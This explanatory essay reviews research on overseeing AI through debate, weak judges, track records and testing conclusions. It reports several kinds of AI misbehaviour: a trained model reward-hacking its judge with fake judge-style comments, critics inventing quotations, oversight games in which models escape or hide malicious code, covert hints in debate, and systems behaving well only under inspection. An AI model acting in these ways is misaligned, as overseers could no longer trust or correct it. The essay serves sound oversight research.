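Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees beforehand on how subclaims combine into a conclusion. Alice must find a sturdy way to split the claim at every level and know the answer to each subclaim, and whoever judges the final claim must judge it correctly. Alice's earlier argument about the bridge would fail immediately if the limit on ρ were below 2, because both of her claims have to be true. With a limit of 2, Bob could pick either claim at random, but after 20 levels his chance would again be one in a million.

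### Whether real arguments are stable

Nobody has shown that real scientific arguments generally meet the condition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that it will hold in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, but its example is a hypothetical vote among drug studies. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

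The example of the instrument suggests looking for assumptions that the conclusion can't do without, since each one adds 1 to ρ. A conclusion that needs a two-thirds majority of studies and five such assumptions therefore has ρ = 9, which is manageable if there are few levels. A derivation with a thousand indispensable steps is not manageable, and much of physics looks more like such a derivation than like a vote.

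Evidence can also look stronger than it is. Sixty studies that reuse one faulty dataset are little better than a single study, and a judge who doesn't know the field may not notice that they share it. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but the proof used the definition of stability that was later corrected. They also asked whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence were independent.

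Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim. As an example of knowledge that may have no compact, stable argument to support it, she described a machine that has learned two languages without ever seeing translated texts. It might translate a sentence correctly only because of countless faint patterns in how people use the words.

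Irving added in the same discussion that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments he cannot defend against. Using two copies of one model would avoid this difference in ability, but the copies might share blind spots.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Fragility doesn't matter in the Lean proofs, because Lean's kernel checks every step. The combination could work for a drug trial whose statistical analysis depends on a difficult theorem. It would not help with a long chain of informal steps that must all be right, like many of the arguments in the physics debates.

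## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Debate can also fail because the judge hears a good argument for the right answer and still chooses the wrong one. Nobody can work out from theory how often people do this, so researchers run experiments. They pick questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and count how often the judge chooses correctly.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In the standard version, they choose at random which of two answers the consultant must defend, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right about half the time.

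### Stories the judge could not read

In two early experiments, very short debates did not help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

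In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with language models as debaters, again with texts hidden from the judge. Judges of debates became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when judges heard from a single consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, according to Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) in *Confirmation bias*. Also in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton used weak models as judges on subjects that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge model the question directly, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

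Hiding a text from the judge leaves her knowing less than the debaters, but it doesn't make her reason worse or more slowly than they do. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader got right with unlimited time. A judge given the story would close the gap within an hour, whereas a layperson given a proof in algebraic geometry still couldn't follow it. The genuine quotations also gave the judge a few facts she could be certain of, which a judge of an argument about economic policy may not have.

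The experiment gives some evidence that debate can save time. The stories were about 28,000 characters long, or roughly 5,000 words, which takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A session averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes, so a judge could get most of these questions right after a fifth of the reading. But she could follow every sentence the debaters wrote, at her own pace.

### Claims about health and science

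Judges often have opinions about vaccines before they hear any arguments, but not about a story they have never heard of. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. Each person said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides (debate) or one copy that argued for a randomly chosen side (consultancy), and then answered again. The models could cite scientific sources. A session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

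In consultancy, where a single machine argues its case, judges who started out wrong switched in 75% of sessions when the consultant was right. Judges who started out right switched in 51% of sessions when the consultant was wrong, so people could tell a right consultant from a wrong one only to some extent. Judges who accepted the consensus did worst, with their accuracy falling from 63% to 56%. The sceptics became more accurate with both debate and consultancy, and the difference between the two methods, which favoured debate, was small enough to be chance.

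Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges knew how reliable their own answers were. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone deciding whether to act would therefore have done slightly better to believe the judge's stated confidence than to assume 50% after a debate, but worse after a consultancy.

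Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment with less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

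This rise is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below 50%. Random guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points on average. The final accuracy of 57.6% is more useful, and corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate leads people to the truth, though it is decent evidence that debate can make people less sure of a false belief.

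In all three experiments with human judges, the judges were nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, although Carro and colleagues' groups were the smallest and their gap could easily be chance. Accuracy with debate varied far more between the experiments, at 84%, 70% and 58%. One likely reason is that judges could confirm more in some experiments than in others. Genuine quotations can settle a question about a story, and a citation gives a claim about COVID-19 at least some support, but 300 words from each side about an unfamiliar technology leave a layperson little to judge by except the quality of the writing. Participants' existing false beliefs probably made the task harder too.

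More judges might help. If 101 judges each had an independent 58% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. But real judges are not independent, since people who share a misconception tend to make the same mistake. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups of people and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy after debate was 65%. Having people discuss the debate with each other and answer again did not improve accuracy further. Panels of seven AI judges were not reliably better than panels of three.

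### Checking a machine that is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, but most people who use AI know that it is usually right and have to catch the exceptions. Recchia and colleagues studied this second situation with questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar.

In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with a language model. They knew the model was right most of the time. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The conversation raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's direct answers.

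Half of these people first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. But they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton's team had found something similar with model judges in 2024. Hearing a second side did not consistently raise the judges' overall accuracy, but it helped them when the arguing model preferred the wrong answer. For somebody who mainly fears a rare disaster, this help may matter more than a point or two of average accuracy.

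The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the model's answer first, and it was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, which the same model had written. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Ten other people who did the research without AI also got 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

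After their research, people became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who checks five claims in the model's answer and finds four correct may feel reassured, even though the answer depends on the fifth.

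Another possible explanation is that the questions that fooled the model also fool anyone who searches the web, since the people without AI made about as many mistakes overall. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how people do on exactly the questions the model got wrong, with and without seeing its answer first, and ten people without AI are too few for that. If the bias is real, it is a problem for oversight generally, because a person deciding whether a new AI system is safe will nearly always know which conclusion would suit the system and its makers.

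Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who consulted a model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. In the data on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the success came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its user can.

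### When the judge is a model

Models are cheaper judges than people, and companies already use them to grade other models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a model as the judge and hid nothing from it. The judge saw a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, together with a stronger model's answer. In the consultancy version, the stronger model then defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither model had to defend something it thought false.

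In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs it made no difference. The score was the average of how well the judge dealt with right answers and how well it dealt with wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, judges nearly always did some checking of their own. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had started to summarise the dispute instead of examining the answer. Five pairs are too few to establish a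 general rule, and because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, it is unclear which matters more.

Carro and colleagues got worse results from model judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47%. Three differences between the experiments may explain why. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so one debater always argued for a falsehood as well as it could, whereas a critic in the other experiment was free to agree. Their questions also covered facts that a judge can't work out by reasoning, as it can with a program or a puzzle, such as what American policy on supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s. And most of the models had already learned the facts in training, so the debaters could teach them little and had many chances to argue them out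 of correct answers.

The last point also makes the title of their paper misleading if a reader takes it to mean that people are better judges than weak models. The people, who started without knowing the answers, finished at 58%, while Claude Sonnet 4 finished at 79% even after its score fell.

Very weak judges may do better when two AI systems work through their disagreement together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average with this method than with debate. Two stronger judges did slightly better with debate. This fits with Gemma's results, since a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from a debate between experts. But cooperation is dangerous if both systems make the same mistake or try to deceive the judge.

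### Debaters that learn from the judge's mistakes

The machines in all of these experiments had never been trained on the judge's decisions. In such training, a model can learn to exploit any regular mistake the judge makes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to check when the judge was being fooled.

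Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, which approved more and more solutions even as fewer were correct. The model declared problems flawed, wrote with false authority and inserted comments made to look like the judge's. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

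With a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near there. Without the critic, it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A model rewarded for answers that were actually correct reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because in a subject without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

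The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was inclined to believe whoever wrote more. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

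### Widening the gap

As machines improve, the gap between them and a human judge will grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how this affects oversight. They used the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half the time, a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

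Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. In one, a model hides a malicious feature in a program and another has to spot it. In another, a model tries to escape from a simulated company. The other two are the party game Mafia and debate, where the judge is the overseer. The researchers rated each model separately in the two roles and compared these ratings with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking. Within a certain range, skill at a role changed roughly linearly with general ability.

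"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" calculates how often a weak overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. It allows for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to work, so four stages that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed only 66% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, the overseer would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% with malicious code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate.

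At this gap in ability, debate was hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Debate looks far better than the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

The separate ratings are more encouraging. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This makes sense if both debaters are copies of the same model, because the honest one improves along with the dishonest one. If the pattern continued, people's judgments would not get worse as the debaters improved, though they might not get better.

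Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have done better just because they knew more of the answers. People will ask a superhuman machine the hardest questions it can answer, and as the questions get harder, the honest debater may have more trouble explaining its case to the same judge.

### Choosing among true statements

A judge can also reach the right verdict but be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts may prove it. If the debater picks the ones that suggest neglected maintenance, the official who closes the bridge may also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody debated whose fault it was.

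Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can convey things the judge never asked about through changes too small for any single check to catch. Suppose that an argument contains many uncertain steps, each of which should come out "yes" half the time, and that the debater raises each chance to 51% to hint at something. Over 100 steps, this adds one "yes" on average, which is too few to notice among ordinary fluctuations of about five. Over a million steps, it adds 10,000, while ordinary fluctuations are about 500. Longer arguments therefore give a debater more room to hint. An opponent can counter this by testing the average over many steps, but the judge then has more to check.

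These theorems are about how much information a transcript contains. Holland and colleagues tested no judges, so the theorems do not show that a person would notice such a hint or act on it. There are experiments on a cruder kind of framing. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because some of them had earlier found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations and put their claims in capital letters, and the judge often believed them. An honest opponent can at least point out such plain deception, but would find it much harder to object to a list of true statements.

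### Longer transcripts and less time

The most useful experiment on the question of speed would give people the same debate but different amounts of time to judge it. No one seems to have run one. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of whether extra time helps judges who start out wrong. In their second study, they told later participants they could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did.

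The closest evidence about people comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judges decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after changing her mind, before anyone could answer her latest reasoning. This suggests that hurrying leads to mistakes but doesn't prove it, because the judges who stopped early may have been careless in other ways.

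Studies that varied the length of debates for model judges have had conflicting results. Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements and found no measurable change. In *MADRAG* (2026), where AI systems debate what grade an essay deserves, a second round made the judge's grades much less accurate. In *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), where they debate whether news is fake, four rounds worked best for texts of under 100 words and five for texts of 100 to 300 words, and further rounds could make the results worse.

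Results from Kenton and colleagues may explain why the answers differ. Letting the first debater reply to the critic made no difference to their ordinary judge. They then handicapped the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words. With the reply, the handicapped judge supported almost as much learning as the ordinary judge did without it. A judge that can work on the problem itself needs only a hint about where to look, while one that can't think for long depends on the debaters to work through it. A person in a hurry is probably more like the handicapped judge, so an extra round might help her if she has time to read it. But a model doesn't get tired or skim, and none of these transcripts was nearly long enough to make a person skim.

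### Judging what no program can check

If the sceptic's second premise only requires people to do better than chance at telling whether a conclusion is right, human judges did so for hidden stories and claims about COVID-19, and may have done so for unfamiliar science. How useful this is depends on the stakes. If a judge is right 84% of the time, acting on her verdict does more good than harm on average as long as a mistake does less than about five times as much harm as a success does good. That limit falls to 2.3 times for a judge who is right 70% of the time, and to 1.4 times for one who is right 58% of the time. None of these judges would be accurate enough where a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, as in the example that required more than 90% accuracy.

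Relying only on confident judgments does not close the gap. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, little more than a quarter remained, and 75% of those were right.

The bigger problem is that the judges could follow the arguments. They lacked a text or background knowledge, but each debate was short and in plain language, and one side was always right. A million-step argument about a new drug would be a different test, because even if the debaters narrowed it down to one readable point, the judge would have to trust that it was the right one. The closest test with people is still Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, which ran into obfuscated arguments.

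## Testing the conclusion or trusting the source

A person who cannot judge a machine's argument may be able to ignore it and test the conclusion. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, is not prime. According to a well-known story, he silently wrote the number on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Finding these factors had reportedly taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience could check them with about a hundred small multiplications, without knowing how he had found them.

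If there is no such test, a person can still accept the conclusion because she trusts its source. But the usual reason to trust a machine is that people have tested its earlier conclusions.

### Answers that are easier to test than to find

Counterexamples are often as easy to test as factors. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this with a calculator in a minute. If they had instead reported that no counterexample exists, a reader could not have checked the claim this way. A machine can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that nothing of the kind exists usually takes an argument.

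A drug trial is expensive, but its cost does not depend on the argument for the drug. Suppose a machine predicts that a drug will reduce the share of patients who die of a disease from 10% to 8%. If researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, they need about 3,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. They would need the same number however long the machine's argument was.

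Trials take years, so a machine that proposed a promising drug every day would soon create a backlog of trials instead of a backlog of reading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that trials may limit what AI does for medicine. But they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation. A simulation would be quick, but people would have to decide whether to trust it.

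Some conclusions have no practical test. Suppose a machine advises a government to change its pension system and predicts that fewer old people will be poor in 40 years. By then the officials who took the advice will have retired, and nobody will know what would have happened without the change. A five-year trial in a few regions would show only whether the machine was right about the first five years, so the government would still have to rely on the machine's argument for the other 35.

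### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical problem extends a known result by known methods and would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a program could mark them without looking at the reasoning. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem.

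The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. On closer examination, they and the specialists found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

Two separate calculations of the same long number are very unlikely to reach the same wrong result by chance, so a match is good evidence that both are right. A mismatch proves that at least one is wrong, so a test can also expose the tester's mistakes. A specialist who learns of a mismatch can check her own reasoning without having to follow the machine's.

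A match is weaker evidence if both calculations rely on the same source. Many of the problems adapt published work, and Astra still solved 46 of them without searching the web. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. If a published formula is wrong, a specialist and a model could both use it and get the same wrong number.

A right number can also come from faulty reasoning. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) mark the parts of each solution separately. The best of the five models they tested fully solved 43 of 63 problems about deriving published results. On other problems, about what would follow if a theory's conditions changed, the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments, even when they could use tools. The problems differ from those in TheoPhysEval, so the stricter marking may not explain the lower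 score. How the machine got the number may not matter to someone who needs only that number, but it should matter if they want to use the same method on another problem.

### Forecasts that come true too late

People can check any weather forecast by waiting to see what the weather does. Traditional hurricane models calculate how the air will move from the equations of physics, whereas Google DeepMind's model has learned patterns from past weather. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. In August the company announced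 that it was making the model open source (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, Google DeepMind, 2026), so other people can test it too.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, said that forecasters don't know why the AI models get a forecast right or wrong (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

In October 2026 conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. A Destin resident deciding whether to leave could not wait to see which forecast was right, and could judge the model only by its record on earlier storms. Testing a forecast therefore mostly helps people decide whether to trust the next one.

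Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center blend several models and compare them with live data from aircraft and satellites. They also give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because people plan evacuations around them. For Hurricane Lowell in September, DeepMind's model predicted the path with much smaller errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions changed far more from one run to the next.

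Forecasts about politics and business take longer to test, and a forecaster's success rate means little by itself. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Contests address this by giving everyone the same questions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the best AI forecasting bots trailed a team of professional human forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bot team trailed by only 0.26 points in summer 2026. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

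People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on 20 August. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first AI win in the Cup.

These contests test predictions about whether something will happen. Someone choosing a policy needs to know what will happen *if* she chooses it, which is harder to test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of how a Democratic victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, nobody can observe what the market would have done after a defeat. Alexander thinks researchers still need to find out how far the bots' success carries over to questions like this.

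### Trusting without having the reasons

A resident of Destin who leaves because of the model's record is deferring to it, as the furniture shop owner's partner deferred to the accountant. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that deference is often more rational than thinking for oneself. It may still look like second best, and Kant, for example, advised people to think for themselves.

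In Hardwig's account, one person can have good reasons to believe that another has good reasons for a belief, without knowing or understanding those reasons. Hardwig believed that relativity is correct, although his struggles with first-year calculus suggested that he might never be able to follow the evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, he argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the problem would get worse as the society learned more.

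Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their team had arrived at a given number in the paper. If people can know only what they have evidence for themselves, nobody knew the result of the experiment. Hardwig thought we should either accept second-hand knowledge or say that the group knew the result although no individual did.

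Hardwig concluded that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds about matters that have experts. They can reasonably refuse to defer if they suspect that an expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is protecting colleagues. He noted that these suspicions matter less among experts, who can examine each other's arguments and will catch a dishonest colleague.

That safeguard disappears if no human expert can examine a machine's argument. People may also lose some of the signs that used to reveal bad experts. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but that "AI has broken that signal" because its arguments look convincing whether right or wrong.

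Hardwig also held that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. It is unclear whether a weather model has anything he would have called reasons, but forecasters do have its track record. Hardwig denied that a layperson's grounds for trusting an expert are evidence for what the expert says, since the case for a claim doesn't get stronger when one more person hears about it. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this part of Hardwig's view but agrees that experts depend on each other.

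Almassi's position seems more natural for someone making a decision. Suppose a resident thinks a storm is as likely to hit her town as to miss it. A model that is right 90% of the time, both when storms hit and when they miss, predicts a hit. She should put the chance of a hit at 90%, even though neither she nor anyone else knows the model's reasons.

Track records are useful even for judging human experts, because credentials can mislead. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by the fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about the cold war, which meant that some of them had to be wrong.

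Chess players have deferred to machines for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a free chess engine (a program that plays and analyses chess) on a phone can beat any grandmaster. Grandmasters accept an engine's assessment that a move was a mistake, sometimes without being able to explain why. Researchers have calculated the result of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can make little sense of most of those moves.

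This deference is reasonable because a chess engine's verdicts are easy to test. A player who doubts one can play the position out against the engine, or let two other engines play it out a hundred times. Few questions outside games are as easy to test.

### What a thousand right answers show

Suppose people have checked 1,000 of a machine's answers, chosen at random from all the questions they ask it, and found no mistakes. If its true error rate is e, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is less than 1 in 20,000 if the error rate is 1%, and about 5% if the error rate is 0.3%. So people can be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives this figure quickly.

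If the machine's error rate is 0.3%, acting on its answers does more good than harm on average as long as a mistake does less than about 330 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the most accurate human judges of debates, that limit was about five times. Short tests leave much more uncertainty about the error rate. After 49 right answers out of 50, as in TheoPhysEval, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9%, which lowers the limit to about ten times.

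Showing that a disaster is very rare would take an impossibly long record. To show in this way that a reactor design has less than one chance in a million of a serious accident each year, engineers would need 3 million years of operation without one. The world has about 440 reactors, so even if all of them used the design, this would take almost 7,000 years. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on arguments about why the design is safe.

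The calculation assumes that mistakes are unrelated. In TheoPhysEval, the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the set. If a thousand answers all depend on one calculation, checking them is closer to making one check than a thousand independent ones.

A track record also applies to the version of the machine that produced it. Lowry told Meszaros that AI weather models get updates within months or even weeks. Developers can test a new version on old storms, but this proves less if the version was trained on those storms.

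### Questions that nobody can check

The upper bound of 0.3% holds only for questions like the ones people checked, and people tend to check what is easy to check. Suppose 80% of the questions people ask a machine are easy to check, and the machine gets 0.1% of these and 20% of the others wrong. A thousand checks of the easy questions would probably turn up one mistake or none, although the machine's overall error rate is about 4%.

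Hurricane forecasts show how narrow a machine's ability can be. According to Lowry, the European weather centre's AI model showed great promise in 2025 at predicting where storms would go, but it predicted their strength less accurately than simple averages from past storms would have. The developers have since introduced a correction. People found this weakness because they could check both kinds of forecast. If they had been able to check only the paths, they might well have trusted the model about strength too.

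A source with a strong record can also have a weakness that nobody has looked for. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that had seemed far better than any human. He slowly surrounded large groups of the program's stones, a threat it could fail to detect. Another program had found this weakness by searching for ways to beat it.

Kapoor and colleagues think there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. In Chandra and colleagues' experience with physics, agents are similarly poor at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a simpler one when they get stuck. One possible reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for answers that a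 program can check, so training may improve exactly the abilities that people can test.

The evidence for a growing gap is still thin. Kapoor and colleagues describe the rejected papers as their first results and plan to repeat the test with better models, while Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify their impressions. The reviewers could also tell the papers were bad, which is less worrying than if a machine did poor work that looked good to every reviewer.

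Many questions that people call uncheckable can be checked, but checking every answer would take too much work. A machine could answer 10,000 hard questions, and people could then check 100 of the answers at random, spending months on each if necessary. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the machine's error rate on hard questions was at most 3%. This works for a difficult calculation or a medium-sized engineering project, but not for questions about the pension system.

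When people cannot check an answer, they have to assume that ability carries over from the questions they can check. They already assume this about human experts, but they have long experience of which human abilities go together and much less experience with machines.

### Asking another copy

When people can't check a machine's answer, they may be tempted to ask the machine again. *Even more on AI and math* describes how ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved a problem that had been open for years, with a proof more than seven pages long. The writer, a theoretical computer scientist, had trouble keeping all the notation in mind and, with a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, asked the same model to look for faults. It found none, which is the main reason the writer suspects the proof is correct.

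Agreement among copies of a machine is less reassuring if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three unrelated machines each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If all three give the same answer, it is right about 99.9% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the answer they agree on is still right only 90% of the time. Real copies probably fall in between. If every copy gets the same 8% of questions wrong and the other mistakes are random, asking a thousand copies can remove the random mistakes but not the shared ones.

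Adding different machines does not always help either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professional forecasters by about 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. Presumably many of the other bots were worse, but the result is a reason not to judge a conclusion by how many machines support it.

A copy can still be useful as a critic. Looking for faults in a finished proof is a different task from writing one, and a fresh copy may not repeat a slip that the first made by chance. Copies also do not always react the same way. When the writer and O'Donnell each asked a copy for comments on a human proof of the same result, O'Donnell's copy was stricter. Models from different developers should be better critics, although they learn from much of the same text. A different kind of check, such as a proof kernel or a test of the conclusion, is better still.

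### Good behaviour during inspections

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have increased people's confidence in the cars without showing how they behaved on the road.

An AI system might behave like this without being programmed to. Training that rewards a model for convincing people could teach it to be accurate only where they can catch its mistakes and to rely on persuasion elsewhere. Tao warns that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal", and the Gemini model that learned to fool its judge is one example.

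A good record on answers people can check is no evidence that a system is honest where they can't check. An honest, capable system and one that is honest only where people can check would both get the checked answers right. If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is honest and capable and a 10% chance that it is honest only where people can check, a thousand right answers should leave her estimates unchanged.

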